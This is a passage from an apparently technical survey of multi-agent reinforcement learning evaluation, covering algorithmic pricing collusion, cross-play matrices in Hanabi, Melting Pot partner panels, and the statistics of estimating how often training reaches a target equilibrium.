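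Two controls support their interpretation. The profit gain was small when the firms had no memory and so could not punish. It also fell, to 16%, when the discount factor was only 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little. The coarse price grid alone could account for up to 12%.

They also compared each firm's final strategy with the best response to its rival. Both firms played best responses on the path in 50.5% of runs, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. The strategies were very rarely subgame-perfect.

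### Is it collusion?

Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices that a reward-and-punishment scheme sustains. High prices can also come from a failure to learn, which economists call spurious collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) discusses such a case, in which Q-learning sellers reach high prices without any memory. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues classified their own result as genuine collusion because of the response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor.

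Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the same market, froze them, and reproduced the original pattern. Prices returned after a forced cut in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. But when they forced a firm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 94% of pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction earlier. In 89% of pairs, play from all 225 states led to the same prices or the same price cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

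These findings make the return of high prices weaker evidence of deterrence, but they don't rule out an equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma agents that punish every defection are at an equilibrium, and they also return to cooperation from every state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may also respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase.

Their best-response calculation is more damaging. With only 225 states, they could compute each firm's exact best response to its partner's frozen strategy. Switching to that response raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both firms were already playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs.

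This is hard to reconcile with 50.5% unless the two papers measured different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only one-step changes at visited states, after which the firm returns to its own strategy. The wording of the 2020 paper fits this reading, because it describes solving a system of linear equations, and a full search for the best response would put a maximum into each equation, making the system nonlinear. The 2020 paper also reports an average loss of 0.2% on the path and 1.8% over all 225 states. A firm that leaves the path permanently could collect improvements of that size period after period.

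Short training may explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped most of their runs after two million steps, and when they trained five pairs until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the evidence suggests that most of these firms are not at a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even though a single undercut isn't profitable. Prices stay high because the firms stopped exploring before either found a better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling this a "self-confirming equilibrium", in which each agent is right about everything it observes but hasn't tested its other beliefs.

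Other learners may behave differently. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained sellers with soft actor-critic, which handles continuous prices. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. Where punishments did not support the high prices, profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Frick concludes that prices in the 36% are mutual best responses, but a one-period test cannot establish this by itself. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm that settled on a much cleaner rule, answering a deviation with one period at the competitive price and then cooperating again. So Q-learning can produce a recognisable punishment, at least in a simpler market.

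It is unclear how much of this applies to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that sellers use Q-learning particularly widely. Customers pay the high price whether or not a threat sustains it, and a regulator can use the regret audits described earlier without proving that one does.

### Cross-play between training runs

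Forced deviations show how agents treat a partner that breaks the pattern. Cross-play tests whether agents from different runs follow the same pattern in the first place:

1. Train several runs that differ only in their seed, and exclude any whose agents do badly even with their own partners.
2. Freeze the policies. For every i and j, pair agent 1 from run i with agent 2 from run j and estimate their return.
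3. Put the results in a matrix, with each run's self-play return on the diagonal.
4. Reorder the runs so that those that do well together are adjacent. Each block of high returns is a group of runs with compatible conventions.

With S runs, the average self-play and cross-play returns are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i V(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2) \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} V(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

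Here the subscript is the run and the superscript is the agent's role. We can illustrate the matrix with a small game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Two agents each choose A, B or C and share one reward. They get 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Suppose two runs settle on A, two on B and one on C.

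| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (B) | Run 4 (B) | Run 5 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (A)** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Run 2 (A)** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Run 3 (B)** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Run 4 (B)** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Run 5 (C)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five runs are at Nash equilibria. The average score is 1.8 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, and the blocks show that cross-play is low because A and B are incompatible. The same cross-play average could have come from five runs that all played badly with agents from other runs.

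A single block in the cross-play matrix doesn't prove that the runs reached the same equilibrium. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim-trigger agents earn 30 in any combination, so their matrix is uniform, even though two unconditional cooperators are not at an equilibrium. In games where the agents' rewards differ, the tester also needs a separate matrix for each agent. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3, and an average of 1.5 would hide the difference.

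### Conventions in Hanabi

Cross-play became a standard test through Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. The maximum score is 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used each of four methods to train 12 two-player models that differed in seed and network design, then paired the models with one another. The baseline was SAD, then a strong self-play method.

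| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Independent PPO, randomness bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, randomness bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to tell which conventions the agents learned. Other-Play discourages arbitrary conventions by randomly relabelling the card colours for each agent during training. A private code such as "a blue hint means play your second card" then fails too often to be worth learning. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Nine give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9, but only if two strangers pull the same lever. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and match a stranger's choice one time in nine, for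 an expected reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

To identify the agents' conventions, Hu and colleagues tabulated how often each action followed each action by the partner. One SAD agent treated a hint at the fifth colour as a signal to discard the first card, while an agent from another run treated the same hint as a signal to play the second card.

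The last two rows of the table come from Forkel and colleagues, who used ordinary policy-gradient training and changed only the bonus for random behaviour. Their runs shared one network design, so the comparison with the earlier rows is not exact. They also proved that, for policies stored as tables, a large enough bonus makes training with exact gradients converge to the same joint policy from every starting point. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play with three players scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also found a large gap for Other-Play with three to five players. Forkel and colleagues' agents scored at least 24.28 in three-player cross-play with the bonus at 0.05, but only 3.57 with the bonus at 0.01.

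Closing the gap doesn't mean the agents have reached a good equilibrium. In the three-action game, a large bonus leads every run to favour C. Every entry of the matrix is then 1, although A and B both give 2. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

Pairing seeds of one program may also miss disagreements between separately written programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this for Other-Play in Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), using 22 variants of the code with eight seeds each. They dropped 11 variants whose agents did badly even in self-play. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so pairing seeds was a good stand-in for pairing variants, at least for this game and algorithm. They also warn that the entries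 of a cross-play matrix are not independent. With eight runs, one weak run affects 14 of the 56 off-diagonal entries. To estimate the margin of error, they therefore use each run in only one pairing per variant.

The pricing firms fail this test. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen firms from different runs, a price-based index similar to the profit gain fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell to 0.138 even when the runs had settled on the same price, so firms that charge the same price can still have incompatible strategies. Calvano and colleagues had let rematched firms keep learning, and the firms' profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Neither result shows that the original pairs were not at an equilibrium, because strategies from two different equilibria can also be incompatible, as when British and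 French drivers each keep to their own side of the road.

### Panels of unfamiliar partners

Agents from other runs of the same method may share habits that the method produces. A tester can try a wider range of partners by using a panel that the agents never met in training, with some members scripted and others trained separately. The tester fixes the panel in advance, groups the frozen agents with its members, and records the returns of both.

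*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, which tests trained agents in more than 80 scenarios. Agents can train in each environment without limit, but they meet its "background population" only in the test. The main score is the average return of the agents under test. These agents outnumber the background agents in "resident" scenarios. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to follow the others' conventions. In "universalization" scenarios, copies of a single policy fill every role.

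The next table gives the return of each of four policies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a panel of three scripted partners and against a copy of itself.

| Policy under test | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects once, then cooperates | Panel average | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 27 | 19.0 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 30 |
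| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 45 | 28.0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 46 | 35.3 | 10 |

Permanent defection has the best panel average, although two permanent defectors playing each other earn only 10 each. The average depends on which partners are on the panel. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have the same score without the partner that defects once. The permanent defector can be identified from the last column, but unconditional cooperation scores 30 there, the same as the two policies that are equilibria.

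The partners' returns are more useful for checking an equilibrium. A partner that always defects earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator but 14 against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so its return shows that defecting is profitable against the unconditional cooperator. Leibo and colleagues also suggest recording the background agents' returns, but to detect harm to bystanders.

A low score doesn't rule out an equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy only has to be a best response to the partners it actually has. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 77% of their firms undercut a grim-trigger opponent within four periods, which ended cooperation for good. This is strong evidence that the firms hadn't learned a general rule about punishment, but not of how they would do against their own partners. Melting Pot also draws the tested policies independently, which by design penalises a fixed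 division of labour. If one agent has learned to clean the river and another to harvest, the pair may be at an equilibrium and still score badly when the draw produces two cleaners.

Training agents for the group's benefit doesn't guarantee a good score either. Leibo and colleagues report that agents trained to maximise the collective reward often performed worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own rewards. Designers who expect their agents to interact with unfamiliar partners should therefore include performance against a panel in the criterion W, and test separately whether the agents are at an equilibrium.

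## Estimating how often training reaches the target

A single run that reaches the intended equilibrium may have been lucky. To find out how often a training procedure succeeds, a tester has to repeat it from many starting policies. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the quantity to estimate the basin-entry probability:

$$p_{\text{entry}}(A, T; W) = \Pr(\pi_T \in \mathcal{B}_W)$$

A is the training algorithm, π_T is the joint policy after T updates, and B_W is the union of the certified regions around the equilibria in the target set. The probability is over the random start and any noise in training.

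The estimate depends on T as well as A. For example, in the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, uniformly random starts, and exact gradients on the agents' probabilities, 9.8% of starts lie in the certified quarter disc around both-stag before training begins. The other starts in the basin enter the disc later, so the basin-entry probability rises towards 12.5% as T grows. A tester who stops early will count some slow successes as failures.

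### Sample, train, classify, count

Physicists face the same problem with power grids and other systems that can settle into several states. They use the term "basin stability" for the chance that such a system returns to a given state after a random disturbance. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the usual estimate, which carries over to training almost unchanged:

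1. Draw N starting joint policies independently from a stated distribution.
2. Train from each one until it is clear where the run is heading.
3. Classify each end point, using the tests for deviation gains and behaviour described earlier.
4. Count the M runs that reached the target, and report M/N.

The error of this estimate is easy to derive. Let X be 1 if a run reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true success rate. The mean of X is p. Since X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add, so the standard error of the observed share is

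$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 100 runs and a true rate of 27%, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. The standard error depends only on the true rate and the number of runs, so at the same true rate, a pair of networks with a million parameters needs no more runs for the same precision than a pair of agents with one parameter each. The number of starts in a grid, however, grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 21 values per parameter, a grid needs 441 starts for two agents with one parameter each, but about 17 trillion for two agents that remember one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have ten parameters between them. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) points out that each run still takes more computation in a larger system.

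Noise in training doesn't change the formula. If a start s leads to the target with probability q(s), a run from a random start succeeds with probability p, the average of q(s), and its outcome has the same variance as it would without noise. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) makes this point for noisy physical systems. One run per start is therefore enough, and repeating starts wastes effort. If the start alone determines the outcome, 20 starts with five runs each give only 20 independent results. At p = 27%, the true standard error is then 9.9 percentage points, but treating all 100 runs as independent would give 4.4.

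Estimating the success rate for a small basin takes many runs, because the error is large compared with the rate. Estimating a success rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs. Tang and colleagues trained PPO with ten seeds on each of four Stag Hunts, where the penalty for hunting stag alone was 5, 20, 50 or 100. The agents rarely reached both-stag, and did so less often as the penalty rose. By their theorem, plain policy gradient with uniform starts succeeds at most about 27%, 9%, 4% and 2% of the time in these games. Ten seeds can show that success is rare, but they are too few to estimate the rate. If PPO succeeded exactly as often as the theorem's limits allow, ten runs would contain no success 68% of the time in the third game and 82% of the time in the fourth.

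The description should also include the number of attempts, because a developer who trains k times and keeps the best result succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, provided the tests can recognise the target. At p = 27%, five attempts raise the chance to 79%. Tang and colleagues train on N randomly altered payoff tables, then keep whichever joint policy does best in the original game. They prove that in any Stag Hunt this method finds the equilibrium where both players hunt stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is 92% for N = 5.

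Runs that start close to a boundary between basins are the hardest to classify, because rounding errors can push them across. Schultz and colleagues tested this on a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries. When they reduced the numerical precision, some starting points led to a different outcome, but the estimated shares from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error. In another system, where every neighbourhood contained starts from several basins, the estimates moved by up to 50%. They advise repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the change with the standard error. In training, slow runs are probably a more common problem. The earlier run that started beside the mixed equilibrium needed nearly 1,400 updates, so a tester who stopped it after 500 should report it as undecided.

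Sweeping a setting, such as the strength of a correction, multiplies the number of runs needed. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) reports that, for networks of 100 coupled oscillators, a Bayesian estimator matched the accuracy of dense sampling while reducing computation by an average factor of 5.75. Nobody seems to have tried this estimator on learning agents.

### The answer depends on where the runs start

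To measure a basin's size, we must first decide how likely each starting point is. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) describes sampling either from a range wide enough to include every possible outcome or only from the starting points that can occur in practice. For learning agents, a uniform grid is an example of the first approach, and a network's default initialisation is an example of the second.

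These can disagree completely. Policy networks usually start with output scores close to zero. If the difference between an agent's scores for stag and hare has a standard deviation of 0.1, its probability of hunting stag is between 0.45 and 0.55 in about 95% of starts. The table varies the payoff an agent gets for hunting stag alone. It assumes exact gradients, taken with respect to probabilities for the uniform starts and scores for the network starts.

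| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Reach both-stag, uniform starts | Reach both-stag, network starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 22.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 77.8% | 100% |

Raising the payoff from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the success rate on the grid but does not improve it for the networks. A grid is useful for mapping the basins, but estimating how often training will succeed requires sampling starting points from the initialisation that training will use.

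Martucci and colleagues define the "stochastic basin of attraction" of an equilibrium as the long-run probability that a learning rule, with a specified distribution of starts, ends at that equilibrium. In their version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent draws its initial action values uniformly between −B and B, where B is a bound on the largest possible return. Their payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could earn the negative values in that range. For an idealised rule in which agents switch directly to best responses, the probability can be computed without sampling, because it equals a share of the nodes in a graph of best responses.

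Grids also introduce error through their spacing. In the original Stag Hunt, a grid with 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 on each axis has 441 starts. Of these, 55 lie inside the both-stag basin, which gives the correct 12.5%. Another 11 lie exactly on the boundary, and if rounding sends them to both-stag, the estimate becomes 15%.

### Early evidence on exploration

Researchers knew by 2017 that payoffs away from equilibrium help determine where training ends. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied "prosocial" agents, which value a partner's reward as well as their own. With the payoffs above, a fully prosocial agent, which weighs both rewards equally, needs to be only 3/8 confident that its partner will hunt stag before doing so itself, down from 3/4 for a selfish agent.

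| Prosocial agents | Reach both-stag, uniform starts | Reach both-stag, starts near 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0% |
| One | 38.3% | 0% |
| Both | 71.9% | 100% |

Here, one prosocial agent triples the success rate from uniform starts but does not change it for agents that start near even odds. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran matrix games with other payoffs, using 100 training runs per setting, and found that one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

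They then moved to games on a five-by-five grid, where the strategies agents try depend on random exploration. In one, a stag moves towards the nearer agent. Both agents earn 5 if they step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. At first the agent being chased tends to bump into the stag while its partner is elsewhere, so it learns to keep away, even if it is prosocial. In a version where the stag runs away, joint hunting was still the better equilibrium in principle, but the agents never learned it because they were unlikely to step on the stag together by accident.

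Another of their games, Harvest, separates the two influences more clearly. Agents can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, the time plants spend young affects what a random policy earns, and so which equilibrium the agents learn, without changing either equilibrium's payoff. Two games can therefore have the same equilibria with the same payoffs and still need separate estimates of how often training succeeds. Peysakhovich and Lerer also expected the network's design to matter, but did not test it.

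### The tabular experiments on peer learning

Shcherbinin and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure whether changing the update rule makes training reach a target more often. They compared plain policy gradient with Meta-MAPG, which adds the own-learning and peer-learning corrections described earlier. Each agent in their Stag Hunt has a single probability of cooperating, so they could test a 21-by-21 grid of starting probabilities. Plain policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the grid points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%.

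To find out which correction was responsible, they ran four versions of the update on 100 paired seeds, in the Stag Hunt and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Update | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 27% [19.3, 36.4] | 8% [4.1, 15.0] |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% [19.3, 36.4] | 8% [4.1, 15.0] |
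| Peer-learning correction only | 42% [32.8, 51.8] | 32% [23.7, 41.7] |
| Both corrections (Meta-MAPG) | 42% [32.8, 51.8] | 37% [28.2, 46.8] |

The own-learning correction made no clear difference to the success rate in either game unless the peer-learning correction was also present. The gap between 32% and 37% in the Prisoner's Dilemma is too small to interpret. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,400 independent seeds per version.

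Shcherbinin and colleagues ran three controls to test simpler explanations. Larger updates alone might have helped, so they raised the learning rate of plain policy gradient until its early updates matched those of Meta-MAPG in average size. Plain policy gradient then had a success rate of 27.2%, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG, so update size does not explain the gain. They also moved the threshold for success between 0.78 and 0.86, and the peer-aware versions succeeded more often at every threshold tested. When they varied the strength of the correction, the share of successful starts rose steadily from 29.8% at strength 0 to 62.8% at strength 5.

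A further experiment tested whether the agents keep cooperating once the correction is gone. Over 2,000 steps and 80 paired seeds, plain policy gradient succeeded in 25 runs, Meta-MAPG with a constant correction in 33, and Meta-MAPG with a correction that is phased out in 34. Cooperation barely changed in the second half of training under either Meta-MAPG schedule. Shcherbinin and colleagues phase out the correction to let the agents settle at an equilibrium of the original game, and don't claim that this improves success.

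At each of the 441 starts, they measured the cosine between the first peer-learning correction and the straight line to full cooperation. The mean was 0.83 and the median 0.88. These values are good evidence that the correction pushes both agents towards cooperation, but not that it aims at full cooperation any more precisely. From any start, the line to full cooperation raises both agents' probabilities of cooperating, so every correction that also raises both has a cosine of at least 0. A direction chosen at random among those that raise both would have a mean cosine of about 0.82 over uniform starts, and pushing both agents equally hard everywhere would average 0.92.

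The cosines also don't explain which starts benefited. Meta-MAPG reached the target from 72 starts where plain policy gradient failed in most seeds, and there were no starts where the reverse was true. The mean cosine at those 72 was 0.84, about the same as elsewhere. Unlike the others, they lay along the boundary between the basins, where a small push can change the outcome.

These experiments counted a run as a success if cooperation passed a threshold, whether or not the joint policy lay in a certified region, so none of them measured basin entry as the paper defines it. The difference probably does not matter in the Stag Hunt. If one agent always hunts stag and its partner does so 60% of the time, their average cooperation rate is 80%. With the payoffs used above (the paper does not state its own), their joint policy is outside the certified quarter disc but still in the basin.

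In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference matters more, because unconditional cooperators also pass the threshold. Shcherbinin and colleagues describe the policies in this game as having a finite horizon, so a cooperative equilibrium may not exist. The 37% is a rate of cooperative behaviour. Finding out how many of those runs reached a cooperative equilibrium would require measuring deviation gains or forcing defections.

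### Overlapping intervals and paired seeds

The Stag Hunt intervals for 27% and 42% overlap between 32.8% and 36.4%. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, explains that two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test gives a p-value below 5%. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.) *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists, among common misreadings, the inference that an overlap means the difference could easily be chance.

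If the 100 seeds in each arm had been independent, the direct test would divide the difference of 0.15 by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.42 - 0.27}{\sqrt{0.345 \times 0.655 \times \frac{2}{100}}} \approx 2.23$$

Here 0.345 is the average success rate, and the p-value is about 0.026, which is moderate evidence of a difference. Planning such an experiment requires a different calculation, because a test can miss a real effect. If the true rates are 27% and 42%, 100 independent seeds per arm would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 61% of the time. Raising this to the customary 80% takes about 156 seeds per arm.

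The seeds were paired, however. Each seed gave every version of the update the same start, so the informative runs are the ones where the versions disagree. Call a pair a gain if only Meta-MAPG succeeded and a loss if only plain policy gradient did. If the correction made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and McNemar's test compares them:

$$z = \frac{\text{gains} - \text{losses}}{\sqrt{\text{gains} + \text{losses}}}$$

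A rise from 27 to 42 successes means the difference is 15, but it doesn't determine the total number of disagreements. The exact p-value below treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss.

| Gains | Losses | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| 31 | 16 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.082 | 0.064 |

The second row is roughly what to expect if the two results for each seed were independent. With 15 gains and no losses, the difference is clearly significant. With 35 gains and 20 losses, its significance depends on which test is used, and with 40 gains and 25 losses, it is not significant at the usual cut-off under either test.

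*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p value, which is the exact test's p-value minus the probability of the observed split. The exact test is too cautious. When there was no real difference, it gave a false alarm in just over 3% of experiments, even with 100 pairs, although its nominal rate is 5%. The mid-p version came closer to 5% and never exceeded it in the 9,595 scenarios examined.

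Shcherbinin and colleagues do not report the gains and losses for their 100 seeds. On the grid, 72 starts gained and none lost, which strongly suggests that losses were rare among the seeds too. If the seeds behaved similarly, the first row is close to the truth and the Stag Hunt effect is real. The Prisoner's Dilemma result does not depend on the grid. Plain policy gradient succeeded in only 8 runs, so at most 8 runs can be losses. With 8 losses, the peer-only version would have 32 gains, and z would be 3.8.

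Pairing helps less when training is noisy. In the neural experiments below, the same seed gives every version the same initial network weights, and Shcherbinin and colleagues conclude that differences at a fixed seed come from the correction and not from the initialisation. But once the first updates differ, the versions see different episodes, and one may find a good strategy by chance. A difference within one pair is therefore weak evidence about the correction's effect.

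### Twenty-five neural runs per version

In a preliminary test, Shcherbinin and colleagues also tried the corrections on neural policies. All versions build on independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own returns. A fifth version, "handoff", uses both corrections for a fixed number of steps and then switches them off. They trained each version with 25 paired seeds in each of five environments, except the own-learning version, which they did not run in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

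In Overcooked, two cooks make soup together. In the layout used here, a counter separates them, so neither can make soup alone. The last column leaves out each version's best seed.

| Version | Mean return | Median | Best seed | Mean of the other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 3.10 | 0 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Own-learning only | 0.06 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| Peer-learning only | 4.77 | 0 | 117 | 0.1 |
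| Both corrections | 2.71 | 0 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Handoff | 0.21 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.1 |

Peer-learning has the highest mean score, but 98% of it comes from one seed, in which the pair of cooks learned to deliver several soups per episode. The other 24 pairs scored at or near zero. If the best seed of each version is left out, independent PPO ranks first and peer-learning ranks close to last. Independent PPO also had four seeds that scored at least 3, while peer-learning had one.

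Even that comparison has too few seeds to show that one version succeeds more often. If the one seed that succeeded under one version is not among the four that succeeded under the other, McNemar's exact p-value is 0.375. With true success rates of 16% and 4%, about 97 independent seeds per version would give 80% power. The whole neural study took roughly 350 GPU-hours for 600 runs, so at the same average time per run, the larger comparison would take a little over 110 GPU-hours. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the Overcooked signal "fragile" and don't claim that Meta-MAPG outperforms independent PPO.

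The handoff version produced no successful seed. The standard error formula would then give zero, as though the tester were certain that the method never works. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) ran into this problem with simulated power grids and used a corrected estimate. The Wilson interval, which Shcherbinin and colleagues use for their tabular results, also avoids it:

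$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

With z = 1.96 and no successes in 25 runs, it extends from 0 to 13.3%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an exact limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to α and solving gives

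$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/N}$$

With no successes in N = 25 runs, the upper limit on the success rate is 11.3% at α = 0.05, or 13.7% at α = 0.025, the value for a two-sided 95% interval. A method that works one time in twenty would produce the handoff result 28% of the time. A tester would need 299 runs without a success to bring the limit below 1% at α = 0.05.

Results in the other environments do not distinguish the versions. Three of these environments are simple games in which agents move as particles on a plane. When three agents had to cover three landmarks, all 25 seeds passed the threshold under every version. In a task where two agents tell each other their goals, between 16 and 18 seeds passed. In a task with one speaker and one listener, none did. In the last environment, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every seed of the other four versions ended in mutual defection. If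 every seed succeeds or every seed fails, the environment is too easy or too hard to tell two methods apart, so the result does not show that they are equally good.

### Faults in measuring success

Shcherbinin and colleagues disclose several problems with the neural measurements, and each can occur in other studies.

Their full set of runs used a success threshold of 0 for both Overcooked and the Prisoner's Dilemma, left over from a pilot, instead of the 3 and 0.5 they list. The automatic summaries therefore counted any return above zero as a success, and readers are advised to look at the returns themselves. In Overcooked, the best seeds of at least two versions, own-learning and handoff, scored above 0 and below 3, so the summaries show these versions succeeding sometimes when they never reached the intended threshold.

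A threshold can also make a small difference look large. In the landmark task, the mean returns of the five versions range from −22.02 to −21.80. Every seed passed the threshold of −25. If the threshold had been −22, more than half the seeds of every other version would have passed, but fewer than half the seeds of independent PPO. Returns in this task form a single cluster, so there is no natural cut-off between successes and failures.

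In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the typical run first passed the threshold at the first evaluation, after 512 steps, when the agents were still acting almost at random. They then learned to defect. A tester who recorded whether a run ever passed the threshold would wrongly count these runs as successes. Basin-entry probability avoids this mistake because it is defined by where the joint policy is after T updates.

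For evaluation, each agent always took its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy. Shcherbinin and colleagues say that this greedy play understates performance equally for all versions. Greedy play can also overstate performance. If both agents in the Stag Hunt choose stag with probability 0.51, they always hunt stag under greedy play and earn 4 each. When they sample from their policies, they average only 2.51 each, and further training leads both to hunt hare. A tester should therefore use the sampled policies to judge where training is heading, even if developers will deploy the greedy ones.

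The Overcooked rewards were also modified. Independent PPO could not learn within a million steps when the environment rewarded only finished soups, so Shcherbinin and colleagues added partial credit for actions such as picking up onions. They did this for every version, so the comparison remains fair, but the agents trained in a different game, which may have different equilibria. The partial credit also seems to have entered the reported returns, because a version's best return of 0.75, averaged over 50 evaluation episodes, cannot come from soup rewards alone. With a threshold of 0, one cook handling an onion could therefore count as successful coordination. A tester who adds such rewards for training should use the original rewards to measure success and any gains from deviating.

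Finally, the Prisoner's Dilemma environment was a substitute for the planned Melting Pot version, in which agents move around a map and collect resources that determine their choices. The Melting Pot software was unavailable, so the experiment used a plain repeated game in which, according to Shcherbinin and colleagues, mutual defection is the expected equilibrium. They call this game uninformative for their hypothesis, which is fair because the target set may be empty.

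### Reporting results with two peaks

The mean and standard error are poor summaries when most runs fail completely and a few do very well. For peer-learning in Overcooked they are 4.77 and 4.58, so the usual 95% interval runs from about −4 to 14, although no seed of any version scored below zero. Resampling the 25 results at random, another common way to get an interval, doesn't help much, because about 36% of the resamples leave out the one successful seed and have a mean near zero.

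A more useful report separates how often training succeeds from how well the successful runs do. It gives the number of runs that reached the target, reached another equilibrium, reached no equilibrium, or had no clear outcome by the deadline, with an interval for each share and the returns within each group. For peer-learning, it would give one success in 25 runs, an interval of about 1% to 20% for the success rate, and a return of 117 for the successful run. With so few runs, it could also list every final return.

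Before the main runs, testers should set the success threshold in the gap between the peaks. If the results really have two peaks, moving the threshold within the gap won't change the counts. If the counts shift steadily as the threshold moves, the runs differ by degree and probably don't fall into separate basins. For paired seeds, the report should give the number of pairs that succeeded under both methods, under neither, and under only one.

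A rare success is worth following up on new seeds, using the observed success rate to decide how many to run. If peer-learning's true success rate in Overcooked is 4%, there is a 36% chance that another 25 seeds would contain no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 74 new seeds.

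## Checking language-model agents trained together

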